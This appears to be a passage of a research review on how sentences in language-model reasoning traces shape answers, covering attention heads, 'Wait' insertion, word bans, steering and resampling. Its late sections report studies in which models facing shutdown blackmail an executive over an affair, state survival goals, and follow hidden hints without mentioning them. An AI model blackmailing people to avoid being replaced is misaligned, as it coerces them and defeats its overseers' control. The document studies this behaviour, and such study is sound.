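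The same heads tended to behave this way on different problems. When the experimenters split the problems into halves, the heads' kurtosis scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is common to attention in general.

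Through these 16 heads, plans, doubts and self checks received the most attention and calculations received very little. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern. The differences looked smaller on the chart, but plans, doubts and self checks each received significantly more attention than either calculations or recalled facts. For this model, the experimenters averaged over the top 64 heads because that made the differences more pronounced. This choice didn't change the ranking, but it did change the size of the gap, so the gap isn't comparable with the one in the Qwen model.

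The attention results are separate evidence that plans and doubts play a special part in a trace, because they involve no resampling. But they rely on the same GPT-4o labels, and they conflict with the resampling results on self checks, which scored low on counterfactual importance. Heavy attention may mark where a new piece of work begins or ends. In the base-16 trace, the sentences that received it include 20 ("Let me compute each term"), 34 (the formula for the number of bits), 42 (the clash with 20 bits) and 59 ("That seems correct"). These sentences are useful to a model that has to locate earlier steps in a long text, but none of them decided the answer the way sentence 13 did.

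A sentence's receiver-head score is also only a weak predictor of its influence in resampling. Bogdan and colleagues correlated the scores with each sentence's average effect on later sentences and found a mean rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The score takes little compute because it needs no rollouts. It could help narrow down which sentences to resample, but it can't replace resampling.

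#### Position and the comparison with base models

A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, whatever its function. Attention weights add up to 1, so a late sentence has to share attention with many earlier ones, which lowers its score. But a late sentence is also closer on average to the text that comes after it, and models attend more to nearby text, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects to cancel out. They found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates any of the findings, and they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences. Self checks tend to come late in a trace, so position could account for part of their high rank.

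The experimenters also tested whether training for reasoning produces this concentration of attention by giving the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which lacks that training. The sentences at the top of the ranking received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. The experimenters call the conclusion somewhat tenuous, because the same comparison for Llama-8B showed no difference. Another weakness is that the base model was reading text it had not written, and its attention might be more diffuse on any unfamiliar text.

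#### Disabling the heads

If receiver heads matter for reasoning, a model should do worse without them. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by disabling receiver heads while a model attempted 32 problems from MATH, 16 times each. They counted an attempt as wrong if it ran past 16,384 tokens without an answer. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers, because receiver heads are more common in this model's later layers.

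| Heads disabled | Receiver heads: accuracy | Other heads: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13% of heads) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27% of heads) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads did not change accuracy significantly from the baseline, whether they were receiver heads or other heads. With 512 disabled, accuracy differed by about 10 points between the two groups. This gap was significant (p = 0.02) and remained so after unfinished attempts were excluded. Some late layers had so many receiver heads that the comparison group had to include a few of them, which would, if anything, make the gap smaller.

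The result supports the claim that these heads are somewhat more useful than others, but it does not show that they are useful because they attend to plans and doubts. The comparison of sentence types for this model used the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, and disabling 128 heads, including those 16, caused no measurable drop in accuracy. Only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were disabled did the choice of heads make a significant difference, and by then even disabling the other heads lowered accuracy by 27 points. A better test would block only these heads' attention to plans and doubts, then compare the effect with blocking their attention to calculations.

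The follow-up forum post mentioned earlier, which questioned the labelling of plans, addresses this question a little more directly. Its author disabled 20 receiver heads in the two distilled models and measured counterfactual importance again on one problem. The importance of plans roughly doubled, while that of calculations fell. If receiver heads carry the influence of plans to the rest of the trace, plans should have become less important. Disabling 20 random heads reduced the importance of most sentence types, although the post is inconsistent about which type was the exception.

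With only one problem, a single influential plan could produce the whole increase. The post also mentions only 12 rollouts. If that means 12 per sentence, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 28 points, so differences between conditions could easily arise by chance. The author reports that disabling receiver heads in Qwen3-14B, a newer model, had no significant effect.

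## Adding, suppressing and steering statements of doubt

When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a statement of doubt, the model usually wrote another in its place, so their experiment shows little about how a trace would end with more or less doubt. Other researchers change the amount of doubt directly. Some add the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish, some forbid such words, some push the model's activations towards or away from backtracking, and some train a model on text that contains a lot of backtracking. Most then count correct answers.

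### Appending "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to improve a model's answers by letting it write more. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The trained model ends its trace with a special marker. To lengthen the trace, they blocked the marker and added "Wait", and the model continued from there. In their example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After they added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

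With this method, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME24 (30 competition problems), from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions). Accuracy on AIME24 levelled off when the ending was blocked six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

In numbers of questions, these gains are two on AIME24, two on MATH500 and six on GPQA. Not all of them come from "Wait", because the method also cuts off traces that run too long and makes the model answer. With the cut-off alone, the model already scored 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA. The experimenters then compared different additions, blocking the ending twice each time:

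| What follows the blocked ending | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| No added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The most useful control is the row with no added word, because the model has to write more there too. "Wait" gave 14 more correct answers than this control on MATH500 and 9 more on GPQA, so the word does affect what the model does with the extra text. But much of this gain only makes up for answers the model lost when it had to continue with no added word. Compared with a normal ending, "Wait" gained one problem on AIME24, none on MATH500 and four on GPQA, and "Hmm" did as well on MATH500 and GPQA.

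Later attempts worked less well. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), appending "Wait" sometimes improved accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. On most problems the models repeated their earlier answer, and on some they switched back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a similar test on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which had been trained to answer within about 4,000 tokens. The experimenters removed the model's answer and end marker, appended "Wait" and let it continue. It used more tokens but did not regain its ability to turn a larger token budget into better answers.

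All these experiments add a doubt where the model was ready to stop. They test whether one more doubt helps at that point, not whether the doubts the model writes unprompted earlier in the trace affect its answer.

### Forbidding the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ban doubt words throughout the trace with a method called NoWait, described in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 problems 32 times and listed 17 frequent words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but", "check", "verify", "alternatively", "another" and "now". For each model, they then found every token containing one of these words and removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". While the model writes, they give the remaining tokens such a low score that it almost never picks one.

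The list covers more than doubt. A sentence with "alternatively" or "another" often proposes a new approach, which Bogdan and colleagues might count as a plan, and "verify" signals self-checking. The ban therefore tests several sentence types at once.

Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark five times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and counted unfinished attempts as wrong. They distinguish models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer, from distilled models, which learn from another model's traces. AMC 2023 is the easiest of their mathematics benchmarks and AIME 2025 the hardest.

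| Model | Type according to Wang and colleagues | Accuracy on AMC 2023 | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Trace length on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 91.3% → 95.5% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | Reinforcement learning | 90.0% → 96.0% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 97.5% → 96.7% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.0% → 61.3% | −18% |
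| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5% → 94.5% | 74.6% → 60.0% | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 56.7% | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | 71.5% → 72.0% | 44.7% → 33.3% | −38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0% → 72.0% | 40.0% → 31.3% | −40% |

The first three models kept their accuracy across the mathematics benchmarks with traces 13% to 31% shorter. The distilled models did so only on the easy problems, and lost 9 to 17 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the traces they learned from, so removing the words stops them from checking their work on hard problems. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, so a difference needs to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. The losses of the three smaller Qwen3 models are large enough, but the gains and losses of the first three models could be due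 to chance.

There are two reasons to doubt the split between model types. First, Qwen3-32B may look resistant to the ban because its starting score was unusually low. Before the ban, it scored lower on AIME 2025 than the smaller 14B, 8B and 4B models of the same series, but after the ban the four models rank by size. Second, the classification is uncertain. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as models with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts QwQ-32B among those that learned from reasoning traces.

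Qwen3-32B also lost accuracy outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond it fell from 69.2% to 63.1%, or about 12 questions, while its traces became 15% shorter. Most of the distilled models lost 5 to 11 percentage points on the same benchmark. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which is listed as rising from 53.5% to 76.3%. This is probably an error, since it would put the smallest Qwen3 model well above the largest.

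Removing some of the words may also do little harm to accuracy because they come in runs. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested a softer version of the ban on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Penalizing eight words saved about 1,000 tokens per response with minimal loss of accuracy. In a separate test, inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times more likely across 20 positions in the text. If one "wait" makes others more likely whether or not there is an error, many of them will appear where there is nothing to correct.

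### Whether the model doubts in other words

If a ban barely lowers accuracy, the doubts may have had little effect, or the model may have gone on doubting without the forbidden words. There is good evidence that models can doubt without them. Wang and colleagues describe an algebra problem on which Qwen3-32B, under the ban, still discarded an invalid root and checked its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times, so in this case the ban removed repetition and left the useful checks.

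In a second example, the image and video model QvQ-72B-Preview got around a ban on the English words "any", "another" and "other" by writing the first two in Chinese and the third in Spanish in the middle of an English trace. These words aren't doubts, but they show that a model can still express the meaning of a banned word in another language. The resilience measure of Macar and colleagues addresses this problem by tracking whether the content itself returns.

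The same example also shows that accuracy does not measure whether a trace justifies its answer. The question was how a pendulum's energy changes without friction. In the unrestricted trace (2,119 tokens), the model recalled early on that the total energy should stay constant, and it returned to this principle after writing "Wait a minute". In the restricted trace (445 tokens), it described the video and never mentioned the principle. Both traces ended in the same option, so they score the same on accuracy. Wang and colleagues consider the shorter trace more straightforward, but it contains no argument for its answer.

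Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested a wider ban on two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The banned words include "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also "I", "we", "let" and "try", which models often use to announce a plan. With the words blocked, the 7B model improved from 63.7% to 66.0% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, two broad sets of reasoning questions, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The 1.5B model lost 3 points on GSM8K and 5 on AIME 2024. As a control, Yu and colleagues banned random words or equally frequent words instead. Accuracy was lower than with the reflection words banned in every comparison, so the models relied less on the reflection words than on ordinary ones. The models also continued to verify and revise without the reflection words.

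Yu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues for one model. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B dropped from 34.7% to 26.7% under NoWait but rose from 21.6% to 23.4% under the wider ban. A likely cause is that Yu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 4,096 tokens, while the same model's unrestricted traces on these problems averaged 7,755 in the NoWait experiment. Under that limit, a ban that shortens traces lets more attempts reach an answer, which can hide the accuracy lost when the model checks its work less. The NoWait experiment has a milder form of the same problem because it also counts unfinished attempts as wrong.

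A model can revise its answer without writing about the revision. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models that reason through internal states instead of words. In 32% of cases, such a model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and gave that as its final answer. This result does not show whether models that write out their reasoning also revise silently, and banning words cannot show that either.

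How much banning "wait" can change also depends on how often a model uses it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, found the word in over 95% of the traces of the Qwen 3.5 models, but in only 17.6% for Mistral 4 Small, 5.9% for Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ban would leave most traces from the last three models unchanged. Conclusions about doubt based on this word alone therefore apply mainly to Qwen models and to models trained on traces like DeepSeek-R1's.

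### Steering towards and away from backtracking

Steering changes a model's activations instead of its vocabulary, so it can affect backtracking however the model words it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied it to three DeepSeek-R1 distillations, including the two models in the resampling experiment by Bogdan and colleagues. They found a direction for each behaviour as follows:

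1. Have the model write traces for 500 tasks, and have GPT-4o label the passages in which it backtracks, expresses uncertainty, recalls knowledge and so on.
2. At each layer, average the model's activations over the passages with a given label, together with the token just before each passage, where the model moves into the behaviour.
3. Subtract the average activation over the whole set of traces. The difference is the candidate direction.
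4. Rescale the direction to the size of a typical activation, so that the directions for different behaviours have the same strength.
5. Estimate how much adding the direction at each layer would change the model's next token, and choose the layer with the largest effect, leaving out early layers that mostly encode particular words.

In symbols, the direction u for a behaviour at one layer is:

u = mean(a | passages with the behaviour) − mean(a | all traces)

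Here a is the activation at that layer. For backtracking, this procedure selected layer 29 in the Qwen-14B distillation and layer 12 in the Llama-8B distillation. While the model writes, the experimenters add u to its activations to get more of the behaviour or subtract it to get less.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking or uncertainty direction increased the share of the text that GPT-4o labelled with that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. The two directions overlap moderately, which the researchers attribute to models often expressing uncertainty just before they change approach. Steering one may therefore also change the other.

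This experiment measured the text of the responses, not whether the answers were correct. The tasks included riddles and open-ended creative problems, for which correctness is hard to define, and the responses stopped at 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the average trace in the resampling experiment. The result shows that these models have an internal control for backtracking, but not whether using it improves their answers.

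*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how often a model's answers were right when it was steered just after proposing one. When the proposed answer was wrong but the model was known to be capable of the right one, suppressing backtracking slightly reduced its chance of recovering, and steering toward backtracking slightly increased it. When the proposed answer was right, the model kept it about as often with backtracking suppressed as with no steering, or slightly more often. The net change in accuracy was close to zero.

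This separation matters when comparing steering and bans with resampling. Suppose a ban turns 10 right answers in 100 into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy stays the same, although 20 answers have changed. The KL divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use would pick up such changes on each problem, because it is positive whichever way the answers shift. Doubts can therefore score high in resampling even if banning them leaves accuracy unchanged. In the steering experiment, though, the changes in each direction were small, so cancellation is not the whole explanation there.

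Timing may explain some of the rest. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the probability of the model's answer jumps, which tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, from one that comes after the jump, when the model is usually rechecking a solution it already has. A ban removes both kinds, so if most are the later kind, it can save many tokens with little loss of accuracy even when some of the earlier ones matter.

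### Verification and backtracking in training

Doubt may also help a model learn to reason. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigates why some models gain much more than others from the same reinforcement learning. The models were trained on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started at a similarly low level, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's traces contained far more verification and backtracking.

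To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the experimenters trained the models on example solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples containing backtracking, the Llama model matched the Qwen model. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if they showed the same behaviours. Examples with an empty trace, or one of the same length filled with placeholder text, left the Llama model at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone was not enough.

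Gandhi and colleagues also ran a test without puzzle-specific examples. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours, rewrote them as worked questions and continued the Llama model's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model performed about as well as the Qwen model, while a version trained on pages without the behaviours improved little.

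This is good causal evidence that backtracking helps a small model learn, at least in Countdown, where solving a puzzle mostly means trying combinations and abandoning those that fail. It is much weaker evidence about plans. Subgoal setting was the closest of the four behaviours to plan generation, but every set of examples that showed any of the behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment didn't test planning alone. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting, but subgoal setting persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking.

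The experiment also shows that a model can keep a behaviour after it stops putting it into words. Early in its training, the Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. It was still rejecting wrong combinations, but a method that looks for sentences of doubt would detect fewer of these rejections.

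Kou and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale, in 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the starting model did badly with that prompt. Other openings, such as "hmm" or "let me check", didn't replace "wait".

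By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces began using "Wait", which they too had not used before. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the second model in the resampling experiment, writes it 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. The frequent "Wait" in that experiment therefore probably comes from training on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

The two studies are compatible if a model can backtrack without a marker word, for example by writing that an approach won't work. Kou and colleagues counted words, while Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini identify behaviours. Kou and colleagues also found that labelling revisions with a language model can produce trends opposite to those human labellers see, so the behaviour counts for Countdown are uncertain. The scores after training are not affected, because the rules of the game determine whether a solution is correct.

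Kou and colleagues also tested what prompts a model to write these markers. They gave a model a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar word within two sentences. OLMo-3, an open model, already used "wait" before reinforcement learning, which raised the word's frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. After this training, the model's use of the markers better distinguished errors from correct steps, but it also wrote them more readily overall, including after correct steps. Banning the markers would remove both false alarms and doubts that follow real mistakes, so the effect on accuracy depends on the proportion of each.

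## Plans, doubts and decisions outside mathematics

A mathematics problem has a right answer, but a model's decision about how to act may not. In October 2025 Macar and colleagues applied resampling to such decisions to find out whether the reasons a model writes down for an action lead it to act.

The main test adapts a scenario that Lynch and colleagues published at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at an invented consulting firm, and reads the company's email seven minutes before the firm is due to wipe Alex and install a replacement. The emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the only person able to carry out the wipe, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

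The experimenters tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and three much larger ones: Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts from every sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six outcomes, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

GPT-4.1-mini also labelled the sentences, using new types: situation assessment, urgency, leverage identification (spotting something that could be used to pressure someone), plan generation, self-preservation and action execution, which covers the text of the email. None corresponds to uncertainty management, so this experiment can test the 2025 finding about plans but not the one about doubts.

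### Ideas that return after removal

All six types scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to return to an idea. Suppose the model writes that the affair gives it leverage over Kyle. The experimenter resamples at that point, and the model writes about the deadline instead. Ten sentences later, it returns to the email about the affair and writes the same idea. The ordinary score counts this rollout as one without the sentence, although the idea still had its effect.

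In an invented example, the model blackmails Kyle in 80 of 100 rollouts that keep the sentence. The 100 rollouts that start just before it fall into three groups:

| New sentence | Rollouts | Blackmail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means the same as the original | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Differs, but the idea returns later | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Differs, and the idea never returns | 15 | 3 | 20% |

The ordinary score uses the second and third groups together. Blackmail occurs in 39 of these 60 rollouts (65%), and the KL divergence from the original 80% is only about 0.06. In the third group alone, blackmail occurs in 20% of rollouts, and the divergence is about 0.83.

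To find out how persistent an idea is, the experimenters measure its resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence and compare every sentence of the new continuation with the original.
2. Pick the most similar one. If its similarity is above a threshold, which is again the median similarity, the idea has returned.
3. Add one to the count, move to the place where the idea returned, and resample from there.
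4. Stop when no sentence passes the threshold or the count reaches a set limit.

The stricter score, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, keeps only the rollouts in which the idea stays away to the end:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

The formula is the same as the ordinary one, except that every sentence Tⱼ from position i onwards must differ in meaning from Sᵢ, not just the sentence that replaces it.

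Plan generation scored notably high on this measure. One high-scoring plan was to email Kyle and make clear that his affair would come out. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly the divergence between blackmail rates of 88% and 90%. They also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four resamplings. Inserting such statements into traces hardly changed the blackmail rate. The experimenters conclude that these sentences probably justify a decision that comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

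The result for self-preservation is more convincing because GPT-4.1-mini had to label a plan as self-preservation if it stressed survival, so some plans counted towards the low-scoring type. But the size of the score is hard to interpret. If a decision splits 90 to 10, sampling error alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts. Averages well below that suggest either that the experimenters pooled many rollouts or that the model nearly always did the same thing from these points. In the second case, no sentence there could have had much influence. Macar and colleagues also say that they studied only the text, so an unwritten motive could still affect the model's behaviour.

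The result for plans is harder to compare with mathematics, because a plan to threaten Kyle with exposure practically states the outcome the experiment measures, while a plan to convert a number to decimal doesn't contain the answer. A model that never plans to threaten him will seldom make the threat. The high score therefore shows that the model tends to write down its decision before acting on it. That is useful to anyone monitoring the model, but it is a weaker claim than saying that planning steers the reasoning.

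The stricter score also depends on what happens after the sentence. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, explain that an estimate of one step's effect that takes later steps into account mixes in whatever else shaped those steps. A rollout may lack a blackmail plan because the model had a thought about ethics in between, and the score would then attribute the harmless outcome to the missing plan. Repeated resampling reduces this problem because the experimenters replace the idea wherever it returns, instead of waiting for a rollout that happens to lack it. The length of the continuation also affects both measures. Sentences early in a trace have longer continuations, which give an idea more chances to match something, so they will tend to look more resilient than late ones.

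### Doubts written by hand and doubts the model writes

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting a sentence into the trace. They repeated the experiment in a related scenario where the model may report misconduct to others. Some of the inserted sentences expressed doubt, while others signaled a pause, questioned the current approach, mentioned consequences or ethics, or suggested an alternative.

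The experimenters wrote some of the sentences by hand and copied others from a different model's traces or from other traces by the same model. They call all of these off-policy, because the model would probably not have written them at that point. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The experimenters inserted the sentences at the five positions with the highest ordinary importance in each trace, but inserting them at random positions gave a similar pattern.

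They also had the 128 characters on either side of each insertion checked to see whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or shifted its plan. An appendix repeats this check on problems from MATH. The table gives the share of insertions the model ignored, then the share that shifted its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
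|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a hand-written sentence shifted the plan almost as often as one the model wrote itself, but it barely changed the decision. Most likely, the model follows the new thought for a sentence or two and then goes back to its earlier course, just as it returns to an idea after resampling. A test that measures only the effect on the next few words would miss this return.

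Two examples suggest why the model's own sentences work better. In one trace, the model considers whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, writes "However, that's speculative", and turns to emailing the board about the risks of the wipe. In another, the model has just noted that only Kyle can start the wipe when the experimenters insert "Actually, I'm not sure about this". It carries on with the details of his keycard. The inserted doubt doesn't refer to any particular idea, as the model's own doubt does. The model's own sentences may therefore work better because they are more specific, as well as because the model is more likely to write them. Likelihood alone doesn't seem to be enough, since sentences inserted by an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities also had weaker effects than resampled ones.

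For decisions, this is a good reason to distrust tests that edit a trace by hand. Such tests will often show too small an effect, and a null result may only mean that the model ignored a sentence that didn't fit. The pattern is different in mathematics, where the model ignored hand-written sentences least often and its own most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. But sentences sampled on the spot also had the highest average effect on a separate scale from 0 to 5, at 3.84 against 3.49 for the hand-written ones. The two measures disagree, so the appendix doesn't settle which kind of edit is the better test in mathematics. These results alone don't justify dismissing the planted mistakes of Lanham and colleagues or the added "Wait" in *s1*.

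### Hints that work a little at a time

A plan to blackmail someone is a visible turning point, but Macar and colleagues found no such point when a hint influences a model without appearing in its trace. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in the mathematics experiment, questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model answered each question 100 times as written and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)."

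They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied the beginning of this trace into a prompt without the hint, first one sentence, then two, and so on. After adding each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times.

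The more of the trace the experimenters transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The unhinted model didn't reject the biased text either, so no single step in it was an obvious error. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly biases each choice the model makes about which fact to recall, how to put it and whether to backtrack.

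Under this explanation, the roles of the sentence types could also change with the task. The circle problem has one formula to recall, but in a question about law or medicine, the model can recall many true facts, some favouring one option and some another. Recalling a particular fact is then a choice, much like choosing a method in mathematics, so fact retrieval would probably have more influence. This remains a conjecture because the experiment did not compare sentence types.

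The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. If such doubts help a model abandon a wrong answer, a hint could do part of its harm by suppressing them. But the drop could equally be a result of the bias rather than a cause, since a model that already has a suggested answer may have less reason for doubt. Adding on-policy doubts to the hinted traces would separate the two explanations.

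The choice of questions also affects how widely the result applies. Macar and colleagues kept only questions where the hint changed the model's answer, but earlier work they cite found that hints fail to do this in more than 80% of cases. They also left out traces that mention the hint. An excluded trace with a sentence like "the professor is probably right" might well show a sudden jump.

### Assessments of a job candidate

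Macar and colleagues again found small effects when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each prompt contained a résumé and a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They chose eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied. On average, 46% of its answers favoured an interview.

Here they changed the method. For each résumé and name they generated 500 traces, but resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences of each résumé into 32 clusters with similar meanings and averaged the effect over each cluster C:

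effect(C) = mean over sentences sᵢ in C of [ p(yes | trace up to sᵢ) − p(yes | trace up to sᵢ₋₁) ]

Each sentence's advantage is calculated for the answer "yes". A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence, but the average over hundreds of similar sentences can be informative. The sign of that average shows whether the sentences favour or harm the candidate.

Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had the most consistent effect. This cluster was among the five most favourable for all eight résumés, and raised the chance of an interview by 1.2 to 7.5 points. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentence reminds the model that it is not deciding whether to hire. Like a plan, it changes how the model approaches the question, though it is neither a plan nor a doubt.

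Other influential sentences assess the candidate. For one résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 points, apparently because the skill is irrelevant to the job. For another, sentences about managing teams, projects and budgets raised the chance by 3.6 points. These sentences mostly repeat facts from the résumé, so they most resemble fact retrieval, a sentence type that scored low in mathematics.

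Some of the smaller effects are probably noise. With one rollout on each side, the margin of error is up to about 3 points even for a cluster of 2,000 sentences. "The candidate is John Smith" is uninformative about the candidate's suitability, yet its effect ranges from −2.6 points on one résumé to +1.5 on another. The results on overqualification also conflict. Macar and colleagues report that sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among those that most encouraged a refusal, and "So maybe he's too senior" did lower the chance by 2.7 points. But "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most favourable sentences for four résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

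The names shifted the decision through sentences like these. Sentences that appeared more often for Black female names than for White male names tended to raise the chance of an interview. The correlation was weak (0.25) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). In a separate statistical model, differences in which clusters appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, but this was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

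Macar and colleagues point out that correlating sentences with decisions would give very different results from measuring the sentences' effects. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a refusal 99% of the time, but its effect is minuscule because the earlier text has already determined the refusal. Most assessments have a small effect on average, but these averages could hide a remark that decides the outcome in one trace out of 50.

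### Science, knowledge and logic questions

An experiment on science questions does find single pivotal sentences. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) places school science questions at the end of a five-turn conversation. The user suggests a wrong answer, often after revealing a personal stake in it. In one case, the user's grandmother lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the main events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, which refers to the tsunami and leans towards the user's suggestion.

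Duszenko tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He ran 20 rollouts from each sentence boundary and called a sentence an anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the traces in which the model gave in to the user contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of those in which it resisted. He concludes that giving in depends on individual sentences, while correct reasoning is spread across many.

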